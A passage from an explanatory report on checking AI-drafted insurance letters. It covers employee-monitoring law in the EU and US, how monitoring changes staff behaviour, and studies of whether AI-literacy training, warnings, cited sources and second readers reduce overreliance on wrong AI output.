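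The insurer could choose two claims per handler each month at random and have staff write those 400 letters without AI. Judges would assess the letters without knowing who wrote them or when, and someone would correct any mistakes before they went out. The insurer also needs a sample from before the AI was introduced, because later samples alone can't show a decline. If 10% of letters were wrong then and 15% are wrong a year later, two samples of 400 are just large enough to detect the difference. Some teams should also start using the AI later than others, so that the insurer can separate the AI's effect from that of a change in workload, which the Polish study could not do.

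The claims also have to be comparable. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that people tend to get more AI help with harder cases, so heavy users may do worse later simply because their work is harder. It proposes regular checks without AI on matched cases, accounting for how well each person did unaided at the start. For the insurer, that means comparing refusals with refusals and having handlers correct some drafts written by colleagues, because its letters depend every day on handlers' skill at finding someone else's mistakes.

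## Legal limits on monitoring staff, and how monitoring changes behaviour

The insurer's log, audits and planted errors all create records of what individual staff did. Many countries restrict such records, so the insurer has to find out what it may collect before it starts. It also has to allow for monitoring changing how staff behave, because staff who know their visits to claim files are counted may open the files more often without reading them.

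### What an employer has to settle first

In the EU, monitoring staff falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identifiable person. Britain kept most of these rules after leaving the EU. An employer has to choose a specific purpose, such as estimating how many wrong drafts staff accept, and can't later use the data for an incompatible one. It also needs a lawful basis, which for the insurer would probably be its *legitimate interest* in sending correct letters. This basis applies only if the monitoring is necessary for the purpose and the harm to staff doesn't outweigh the employer's interest. Consent is usually a poor alternative, because few people feel free to refuse their employer.

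If the monitoring is likely to put people's rights at high risk, the employer must first carry out a *data protection impact assessment*. This document sets out the data, the purpose, why the employer needs the data, the risks to staff and how the employer will reduce them. Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), also tells employers to use the least intrusive means, explain the monitoring in plain terms, and give workers the information held about them on request. A claims handler could therefore request her own approval times and planted-error results.

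Some countries also give worker representatives a role. French employers must consult the works council, a body of elected staff representatives, before introducing a system that monitors staff, according to Flichy Grangé's *The French Data Privacy Authority (CNIL) imposes a 100 000€ fine* (2025). In Italy, an employer needs a union agreement or permission from the labour inspectorate for tools that make remote monitoring possible. Global Referral Group's *Privacy e lavoro* describes an Italian employer that had a union agreement but was still fined €84,000 for indiscriminate checks on web browsing.

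American employers have much more freedom. The United States has no general federal data protection law like the GDPR, and the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts intercepting messages but has exceptions for consent and some business uses. In most states, an employer can monitor work accounts and computers after telling staff in a handbook. New York requires employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor their email, calls or internet use, and California gives staff of larger companies rights over their personal data.

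### Logs that nobody looks at

An employer can break the law by keeping records of staff activity, even if it never uses them. In April 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined the Lombardy region €50,000, half of it for keeping logs of employees' web browsing for 12 months. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 29 aprile 2025* (2025) says the region split the data between three suppliers so that none could identify an employee alone. One held records of which network address had visited which site, another could match the address to a computer, and the third could match the computer to an employee. The region said it had never used the logs to check on an employee's behaviour.

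This was not enough, because the region could still have combined the data. DLA Piper's *The Garante issues first GDPR fine over employees email metadata privacy breach* (2025) explains that under Italian law the rules apply whenever monitoring is possible, even if it never happens. The region signed a union agreement after the inspection, but this could not justify what it had collected before. The insurer's log has the same weakness, because storing the handlers' names separately makes misuse harder but the log still contains personal data.

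The authority ordered the region to cut retention of browsing logs to 90 days, encrypt employees' names, and investigate security problems by department before looking at any individual's computer. It also ordered the region to anonymise records of failed attempts to open blocked sites. An Italian employer that blocks chatbots would probably run less legal risk by counting attempts to open them by department than by identifying who made them. Ignoring such limits can also make the data unusable. Garante Privacy notes that the region could not use data it had processed unlawfully, apart from an exception for court proceedings.

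### Approvals that are too fast

Flagging letters that staff approve within seconds would closely resemble a practice in Amazon's French warehouses. When a worker storing goods scanned an item less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one, the system flagged a possible error. In 2023, France's data protection authority ruled that this was excessive, as was an indicator that recorded when a scanner had been idle for ten minutes or more, and fined the company €32 million, according to CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024).

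In December 2025 France's highest administrative court overturned part of that decision. According to PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring*, the judges accepted the 1.25-second signal because Amazon used it to find storage errors and not to impose a working speed. They also accepted the idle-time indicator, but agreed that Amazon had broken the law by keeping every indicator for 31 days without showing why it needed each one for that long. ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026), a digest of court rulings, confirms that the fine fell to €15 million.

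By analogy, the insurer has a good argument for flagging an eight-second approval so that somebody can recheck the letter, but a weaker one for storing every handler's approval times for a month in case they prove useful. CNIL considered weekly totals for each employee sufficient for appraisals and training.

Measuring inactivity in an office is riskier. In December 2024 the French authority fined a property company €40,000 for excessive surveillance. The company's software registered when an employee had not touched the keyboard or mouse for a set period of 3 to 15 minutes, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The company also filmed staff continuously with sound, and the fine came before the Amazon ruling, so the case does not establish a safe number of minutes. Measuring idle time would be of little use to the insurer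 anyway, because a handler who spends four minutes reading a difficult refusal without touching the mouse would look idle while doing what the insurer wants.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, so employers must comply with both. Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk must design them to log events automatically. Organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Employers must also inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work.

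These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the Act, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as recruitment. For systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. A type of system already on the market when its rules start to apply is largely exempt until its design changes significantly.

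Software that drafts letters about burst pipes is probably not high-risk, but the Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour. An AI tool that scored the insurer's handlers for carelessness could therefore bring heavier legal duties than the letter-writing system it was meant to make safer. For a high-risk system, the six-month minimum would also conflict with keeping records only briefly. The insurer could keep the record of what the system did but remove the handler's code earlier, provided it doesn't need the code to investigate a fault.

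### Collecting less

Most of the insurer's questions are about the department, so it can answer them with little data about individuals:

| What the insurer wants to know | Intrusive method | Method that needs less personal data |
|---|---|---|
| How many people use unapproved AI tools? | Browsing histories by name | Number of devices in the department that contacted AI services |
| Do staff check drafts against the file? | Screen recordings | A yes or no for each draft, reported by team |
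| Do edits correct the facts? | Keystrokes | A note of whether the payout, deadline or policy number changed |
| How many planted errors do staff catch? | A running score for each handler | Results pooled by team, with private feedback to the handler |

The insurer loses very little by pooling handlers' results on the planted errors, because a handler's own score would mostly reflect luck for years, and keeping named records for that long would be hard to justify.

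Group results can still expose individuals. If the insurer publishes figures for a team of 20 and for its 19 permanent staff, anyone can subtract to find the one trainee's result. It should set a minimum group size and avoid publishing figures for groups that differ by only one or two people.

Safe retention periods differ by type of data. The French court found 31 days too long for Amazon's full set of indicators, while the Italian authority allowed 90 days for Lombardy's browsing logs. DLA Piper puts the Italian limit for email metadata, such as senders and subject lines, at 21 days unless the employer has a union agreement or official permission. The insurer should set a period for each field based on how it uses that field. It could keep the link between a planted error and a handler until she has seen her feedback, then delete the link and keep only the monthly totals. It could delete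 the AI's original drafts once the auditors have drawn and checked their sample.

The employer should also separate measurement from discipline. The analysts who hold the data should not report to the handlers' managers, and a written rule should prevent managers from asking for named results. If there is a serious suspicion of misconduct, such as fraud, a different team can open an investigation with its own legal basis. Without this separation, staff have good reason to see a quality study as a search for people to blame.

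### How staff respond to monitoring

Monitoring does not seem to make people work better in general. Ravid, White and colleagues (2023), in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, though it did increase stress. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, also found no link with performance, but did find slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more counterproductive behaviour. These averages cover many jobs and kinds of monitoring, so monitoring might still improve a particular habit, such as checking a payout, but an employer would have to demonstrate this.

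Ravid and colleagues found that organisations could expect more positive attitudes from staff if they monitored openly and less invasively. But in research by Holt, Lang and Sutton, which Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* summarises, potential job applicants thought less of the ethics of a company with heavy monitoring, even when they read the usual justifications for it. In survey figures from Personnel Today's *Workplace monitoring guidance*, 83% of people considered monitoring personal devices intrusive, compared with 47% for monitoring timekeeping and access.

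Staff who want to avoid monitoring can therefore move to the devices their employer is least able to monitor. Suppose the insurer announces penalties for unapproved AI tools. Its logs had been detecting 27 of the 45 people who used them, or 60%, but half of those 27 now switch to their phones. The logs flag about 17 people instead of 30, including the same three false flags. If the insurer still assumes that the logs detect 60% of users, its corrected estimate falls from 45 to about 22. A manager would conclude that the penalties had halved unapproved use, although nobody has stopped. The insurer would have to retest the logs after any change that gives staff a new reason to avoid them.

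Staff can also satisfy the measure without doing the work. In the insurer's earlier test, handlers accepted 21% of wrong drafts when they opened the claim file and 50% when they didn't. If a manager made opening the file a target, and everyone then checked as well as those who already opened it, staff would accept about 103 of the 500 wrong drafts a month, down from 200. If those who hadn't been opening it just opened and closed it without checking, staff would still accept 200, but the dashboard would show a perfect score. A measure that predicts good checking may stop doing so once staff are rewarded for meeting it. Audit results are harder to fake than clicks, but staff can game them too, by rejecting anything that looks doubtful.

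Finally, people may check only when they think someone is watching. The insurer can test this by telling staff that it plants errors throughout the year, then announcing some test weeks but not others. If staff accept 25% of the planted errors in announced weeks and 40% in the rest, the higher figure is closer to the normal rate. Hiding the whole programme would be legally risky and would damage trust. The French company in Flichy Grangé's report was fined €100,000 for hidden cameras installed to catch thieves, because it could not show that they were temporary and proportionate.

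### Penalties or disclosure without penalty

There are good reasons to punish hidden AI use. A rule without consequences is unfair to those who follow it, and a claims handler who pastes a claimant's medical history into a free chatbot puts the claimant at risk. Asking staff to disclose their AI use may also achieve little, since few authors disclose theirs even when journals require it.

It is less clear that penalties work. American courts have been fining lawyers over invented citations since 2023. The number of cases keeps growing, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the fines. ICML rejected papers by reviewers who broke its AI ban, but it did so too recently to show whether fewer will break the next one. Penalties also deter only people who expect to be caught, and people can make that unlikely by using AI on a phone.

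The argument for disclosure without penalty is that an employer can't fix a problem it doesn't know about. Aviation has used this approach for decades. American pilots who report an unintentional breach of the rules to a scheme run by NASA within ten days generally escape a penalty, though the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. If a handler admits that she uses a chatbot because the official tool gets appeal deadlines wrong, the insurer learns about both the hidden use and the fault in its own tool.

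Promising not to punish staff doesn't guarantee that they will be candid, because the promise can't stop coworkers from thinking less of someone who uses AI, as participants did in the experiments by Reif and colleagues. The insurer could make disclosure feel less like admitting a fault by having staff answer the same question in its software for every letter: "No AI, official tool or other tool?"

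On this evidence, disclosure without penalty is the better starting point, mainly because penalties would make hidden use harder for the insurer to measure. Nobody has shown that removing penalties leads to fewer wrong letters. The promise of no penalty should cover AI use that staff disclose and planted errors that they miss, but not lying in a disclosure or repeatedly putting claimants' data into a forbidden tool after a warning. The insurer also cannot promise to keep every admission to itself, because the GDPR requires organisations to report most personal data breaches to the regulator within 72 hours.

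The insurer could test the policy by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of its teams and comparing their disclosures and audited letters with those of the other half. A rise in disclosures alone would be ambiguous, because staff who feel safe admitting to AI use may also start using it more. If disclosures rise but the auditors find just as many bad letters, the insurer will know more about how its staff work, but claimants will not benefit until it acts on that knowledge.

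## What training alone changes, and what checks built into the work add

An employer that finds its staff accepting too many wrong drafts will probably send them on a course. If it then counts completed courses as proof that the risk is under control, it has taken a *training-only approach*, which works only if people who learn about AI go on to accept fewer of its errors. Few trials have tested this. Some that bear on it trained every participant, so they can't show what the training changed:

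| People | Teaching | AI they used | Untrained group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 Estonian school students | A text, read in about four minutes | GPT-4o | Yes, assigned at random |
| 185 American medical students | One lecture | A chatbot in a teaching exercise | No |
| 116 French pupils | A two-hour workshop | Mostly GPT-4o mini | Yes, assigned by class |
| 72 physicians | At least 10 hours | ChatGPT-5.1 | No |
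| 44 physicians in Pakistan | 20 hours | GPT-4o | No |

All the models named in the table were out of date by late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and the remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, so the exact rates below won't apply to current systems.

### A few minutes of reading

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly gave 36 final-year school students one of two texts. The full text explained how ChatGPT generates answers, showed examples of it making things up, and advised readers on how to use it. The control text contained only a general introduction. The students then worked on eight maths puzzles, each shown with an answer from ChatGPT that was right for four and wrong for four. They could use that answer or choose from the remaining options.

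| | Full text (19 students) | Control text (17 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted (overreliance) | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Right answers rejected (underreliance) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d-prime, from the group averages | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| Acceptance threshold, c | −0.15 | −0.51 |

The difference in underreliance was statistically significant, but the difference in overreliance was not. Students who read the full text had a higher threshold for accepting answers, and their d-prime, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about half the control group's.

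The d-primes are very rough because they come from group averages on only eight puzzles, and the gap of 0.36 between them has a margin of error of about 0.7. The trial also had so few students that the text could have reduced overreliance by as much as 27 percentage points or increased it by as much as 13. The trial is good evidence that the text made students more reluctant to accept ChatGPT's answers, but weak evidence about whether it harmed their judgement.

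This kind of reluctance would lead to many needless rejections at the invented insurer, where 9,500 of the 10,000 monthly drafts are right. If a course changed both rates by as many points as the Estonian text did, staff would accept 36 fewer wrong drafts a month but reject about 1,680 more right ones. That is 47 needless rejections for each error prevented, compared with 11.4 if team A adopted team B's habits.

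Teaching people to doubt a draft does little good if they can't write a better one. Across both groups, the students rejected wrong answers 69 times, and 47 of those times they then chose another wrong answer.

Readers of the full text said they knew more about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, although they didn't feel significantly better informed about its limitations. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that adults who played a language model in an interactive exercise rated their AI literacy at 55.2, against 51.4 for a control group. An employer that asked only for such ratings would have judged the Estonian text a success. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds on the full text. An employer can't exclude staff who click through a course, so the same text might change even less at work.

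Other short texts have reduced overreliance. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief warning that an AI system performed worse on unfamiliar data had this effect. In another, by Morrill and Noetel, a five-minute text reduced underreliance as well. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated systems used in earlier experiments.

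The content of the text may matter too. Chiang and Yin warned people where the system was weak, so they could be more careful there and carry on as usual elsewhere. A general account of how language models work doesn't help a reader tell which of eight answers is wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that fits this explanation. Descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people spot its errors in three kinds of task.

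### Lectures and workshops

Practice may change behaviour more than reading does. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils discussed flawed AI answers, then in small groups predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it and improved it. Two days later they solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

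| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used a poor suggested prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used a good suggested prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who attended the workshop rejected more of the poor prompts but not significantly more of the good ones. The rejection rates give a d-prime for prompts of about 0.62 with the workshop and 0.38 without it, but the study found no statistically significant difference in how well the two groups told good prompts from poor ones. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored modestly higher on the problems.

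The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the school assigned whole classes according to the timetable. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and they may have differed from those who took it. The test took place only two days after the workshop and covered much the same habits that pupils had practised there. It did not measure whether they would check a fact against another source. A claims handler needs that skill most, because a well-worded prompt can still produce a letter with the wrong payout.

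Better prompting can improve an AI's advice. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports a study of 60 people who ranked items by their importance for survival. When people told the AI their own poor rankings, its advice got worse because it tended to repeat their mistakes. After the participants received training in prompting, the AI repeated fewer of these mistakes, though it still repeated some. Everyone had some training between the first and second attempts, so practice alone may explain part of the improvement.

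In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on what AI can and can't do. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the students whose accuracy stayed the same. Students seem to have noticed when the AI changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Every student got the lecture, so the study can't show whether the lecture reduced the number who were misled.

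### Twenty hours of training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested people with much more training. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. In summer 2025 they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

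Physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and sensible next steps, according to the trial's registration (Lahore University of Management Sciences, *Trust or Verify?*, 2025). Those who received only error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those who received some recommendations with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group.

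The errors probably lowered scores more on the affected cases than these averages suggest. The unadjusted difference of 11.6 points covers all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 23 points on the cases that contained them. Some physicians also never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

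The trial can't show what the 20 hours of training achieved, because it didn't give the same flawed recommendations to physicians who hadn't taken the course. Those physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 25. The result does show that these physicians were still vulnerable to flawed recommendations after the course, which is enough for a hospital to reject a certificate of completion as proof of safety.

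### Training in workplaces

In a 2023 experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared trained and untrained consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was a business problem on which GPT-4 tended to lead people to the wrong answer. About 84% of the consultants who worked without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those who used GPT-4 without training and 60% of those who used it after a short introduction to prompting. The introduction didn't protect consultants from the model's errors, and may have encouraged them to rely on it more.

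A more recent workplace trial, reported in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), measured quality instead of errors among 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant used in the trial. One group had standard training in Copilot's features, and the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner" by giving it context and refining its answers over several exchanges. On a writing task afterwards, the second group scored 18.1 out of 20 and the first 17.3, a difference that was not statistically significant.

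The trial provides little evidence on whether either course would help staff catch mistakes. An AI model graded the documents and gave 68% of them full marks, which left little room for one group to do better. The standard course ran in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and 55% of the afternoon group handed in no document, compared with 37% of the morning group. A larger share of the afternoon group's documents got full marks (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that measure only after seeing how many documents had full marks.

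Much larger trials have tested training against phishing emails, which criminals send to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Spotting these emails resembles checking AI drafts because staff have to notice a few bad messages among many harmless ones. Employers also test them with planted examples. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system over eight months. Staff who had recently taken the compulsory annual course were no less likely to fall for the emails. Training shown immediately after a mistake lowered the failure rate by less than two percentage points on average, and most people spent a minute or less on it.

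Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun reached a similar conclusion in *Phishing in Organizations* (2022), a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees at one company. The usual practice of giving people training material after they click on a simulated phishing email did not make them more resistant, and seemed to make them more likely to click on later ones. Warnings on suspicious emails helped.

The comparison with AI has limits. A criminal designs a phishing email to deceive, and people may click on it in a second, whereas checking a letter against a claim file takes several minutes and some knowledge of the policy. A course may therefore have more to teach claims handlers. But the phishing studies show that a course can reach thousands of employees every year and hardly change what they do.

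### Why people who can check may not do so

A trained employee may skip a check because it isn't worth her time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who decides how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to check the result. Even an unbiased worker may check less than her employer would like, because she has to do the checking and much of the harm from an error falls on the employer. In the model, a tiny difference in two workers' ability to check may also lead to very different behaviour.

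Suppose a check at the invented insurer takes six minutes, or £2 of staff time, and an accepted error costs the insurer £100. A handler who checks a draft catches 60% of errors before a training course and 80% afterwards. If 5% of drafts are wrong, the average check is worth £3 to the insurer before the course (5% × 60% × £100) and £4 after it. Both figures exceed the £2 cost of a check, so the insurer wants her to check every draft both before and after the course.

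The handler cares less about a wrong letter than the insurer does:

| What a wrong letter costs the handler (invented) | Value to her of one check, before the course | After the course | Does she check, at £2 of effort? |
|---|---|---|---|
| £40 | £1.20 | £1.60 | Never |
| £55 | £1.65 | £2.20 | Only after the course |
| £80 | £2.40 | £3.20 | Always |

The same course has no effect on whether the first handler checks, gets the second to check everything instead of nothing, and makes the third, who already checked, somewhat better at it. Real people are less calculating, but the example suggests why the same course might work in one office and fail in another. If the software showed the relevant page of the claim file next to each draft and a check took only three minutes, all three handlers would find checking worthwhile even without the course.

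### Warnings about a particular answer

Physicians with AI training did better when they also had warnings about individual cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, asked 72 trained physicians to assess six written cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. A control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

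- **An accuracy cue** gave ChatGPT's score on a benchmark, so that physicians would know roughly what to expect of it.
- **A case-specific warning** rated the accuracy of each recommendation with a number and a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences required at least ten hours of AI training, so the cues improved on what these physicians did with training alone. This trial and the earlier one used different models and made different comparisons, so the gain doesn't show that the cues recovered half of the earlier trial's 14-point loss.

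The physicians always saw the two cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light seems more likely to have helped, since physicians can't tell from a single accuracy figure which recommendation is wrong. The overall score also combines cases with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show whether amber and red lights made physicians reject some good recommendations.

The planted errors may also have made the warnings look more reliable than they would be in a hospital. The researchers inserted mistakes that ChatGPT had not made, and three other models may find such mistakes easy to spot. Similar models might also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, and the light would then be green. Before using such a system, the insurer should test it on real errors from its random audits as well as on planted ones.

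General warnings are easier to add but less dependable. Blanchard and colleagues conclude in their review that such warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures studied. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how far medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by particular false statements from it.

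Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, obtained a better result from a general warning, at least on one task. Their 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions, saw GPT-4o's advice and then answered again. Some saw the plain advice. For others, the researchers added a reminder to verify it, highlighted words the model was unsure of, or removed the final answer so that people had to work it out from the argument. The figures below cover cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer:

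| Advice shown | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | d-prime, from these rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 |
| With the final answer removed | 58% | 37% | 0.53 |

Only the reminder produced a statistically significant improvement in the ratio of right to wrong advice that people adopted. Highlighting and removing the answer led people to adopt less wrong advice. People also seemed to adopt less right advice, but that drop could be due to chance.

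The reminder's success may not last or transfer to other work. Each person answered only two logic questions. On a second task, estimating the number of beans in a jar, none of the three changes reliably improved the balance. Bo and colleagues also point out that people may learn to ignore a warning they see every time, and a claims handler would see this one 50 times a month.

### Answering first and forced pauses

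People may rely on AI less if they form a view before seeing its answer. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first. Physicians deferred especially strongly when the recommendation came with an explanation.

But people who answer before seeing the AI's output can become too attached to their first answer, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined. Answering first also takes time, and a handler who had to write her own letter before seeing the draft would gain little from the AI.

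The insurer could instead ask the handler to enter only the payout, the appeal deadline and whether the claim succeeds before she sees the AI's draft. The software would then highlight any difference between her entries and the draft. This would take perhaps a minute or two, and it covers the facts most likely to harm a claimant if they are wrong. It wouldn't catch an error that she and the AI both make, or a misleading sentence elsewhere in the letter.

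In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three ways of slowing people down when they used AI to choose healthier meals. Participants had to ask for the AI's suggestion, make their own choice before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it to appear. Together these designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The benefits were also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help least.

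More time does not necessarily improve judgement. In the Estonian trial, Puppart and Aru found that students who took longer over ChatGPT's wrong answers accepted fewer of them (correlation of −0.41), but those who took longer over its right answers rejected more of them (0.35). The slower students may simply have been more sceptical. A delay on the insurer's "approve" button would not ensure that staff used the time to read.

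Extra steps can also make work worse. In another part of the Gap trial, Farach and colleagues had some pairs of employees write a plan by a fixed procedure, which was to discuss it on a video call and then have Copilot draft it from the transcript. Other pairs worked however they liked. The average score was 10.7 out of 22 with the fixed procedure and 15.6 without it, and 27% of the pairs assigned to the procedure produced no document, compared with 4% of the others.

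Many of these pairs couldn't connect to a call or used Copilot separately. The grading model also gave longer documents higher scores, and this comparison too was between morning and afternoon sessions, but the gap seems too large for tiredness to explain all of it. Although the procedure was meant to improve collaboration rather than catch errors, an employer that adds a check should try it with a few teams first and count the work that doesn't get finished.

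### Sources and explanations

Links to sources can reduce both kinds of mistake. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult questions with answers prepared using 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity. They varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Answer shown with | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | d-prime, from these rates |
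|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation only | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Sources only | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

The negative values mean that people agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong. Sources raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by ten, so unlike the Estonian text, they reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance.

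Most of the benefit depends on people using the sources, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened one also spent about twice as long on each question. Participants chose whether to click, so part of the difference may be that more careful people were more likely to do so. The links in the study mostly led to accurate and relevant pages, whereas an AI system at work may cite a page that doesn't support its claim. Several participants said that just having links made an answer seem more credible.

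Explanations made people more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. People were less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (69.7%) than when the explanation was consistent (83.3%). One contradictory explanation said that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave figures that put the share at about half.

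Specialists may benefit more from explanations because they know enough to find fault with them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, physicians were better at correcting a model's errors when its output included the reasoning behind the diagnosis. An explanation of why an insurance claim fails might help an experienced claims handler spot a misread policy, but reassure a trainee. Showing the policy clause itself would be safer for both.

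### A second reader

A second person can catch errors that the first one missed, but reading everything twice is expensive. The insurer could have a colleague read only the refusals and settlement offers that a handler has already accepted. These two kinds of letter make up 2,500 of the 10,000 drafts and contain 400 of the 500 errors. If handlers accept 40% of the wrong drafts and 95% of the right ones, they pass on 160 wrong drafts and 1,995 right ones:

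| Second reading at the invented insurer, per month | |
|---|---|
| Drafts read a second time | 2,155 |
| Staff time, at six minutes each | About 215 hours |
| Errors stopped, if the second reader catches half | 80 |
| Right drafts needlessly rejected, at 5% | About 100 |

The second reading takes about 2.7 hours and produces about 1.25 needless rejections for each error it stops. That is far fewer rejections than the 47 per error implied by the Estonian text, because the second reader sees only the kinds of letter in which errors are common.

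The assumption that the second reader catches half is the weak point, since a draft that misled her colleague may mislead her too. Hiding the draft from her would reduce this risk but not remove it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors handled 260 simulated consultations, some with an assistant built on GPT-4o and some without. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see it (57%) and in 19 of the 47 where they couldn't (40%).

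The difference between 57% and 40% was not statistically significant, and the researchers had chosen difficult cases. The 40% figure suggests that a difficult case can mislead doctors and AI in the same way, so a second doctor working without the assistant might have confirmed many of its mistakes. A second reader is most useful if she has information that the first reader and the AI lacked. At the insurer, that could mean phoning the claimant or the garage instead of rereading the same file.

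### Testing a course and a check together

The physician trials don't show how much training adds once a good check is in place. The insurer could find out by randomly dividing its 200 staff into four groups of 50. One would take a course, one would get the relevant page of the claim file beside each draft, one would get both, and one would get neither. If handlers received an average of one planted error each month, the two groups with the course would receive 100 errors a month in total, as would the two without it. The insurer could use the same 200 errors to compare staff who have the page with those who don't.

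The insurer needs about 350 planted errors on each side of a comparison, or three and a half months of testing, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in overreliance from 40% to 30%. Testing whether the course helps staff who already have the page would take twice as long, because that comparison uses only two of the four groups. If colleagues are likely to pass on what they learned, the insurer should assign whole teams instead of individuals, which would lengthen the test further. It should also audit how many correct drafts each group rejects, in case the course has the same effect as the Estonian text.

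## Setting literacy requirements by role

A general AI course teaches everyone the same thing, but people in different jobs can make different mistakes with the same system. At the invented insurer, a claims handler may approve a letter with the wrong payout, while her manager may set a target that leaves her no time to check it. A *role-based requirement* is a stated ability that someone must demonstrate, based on how their job uses AI. European law encourages employers to consider what each job involves, but for most AI systems it doesn't require them to test anyone.

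### What Article 4 requires

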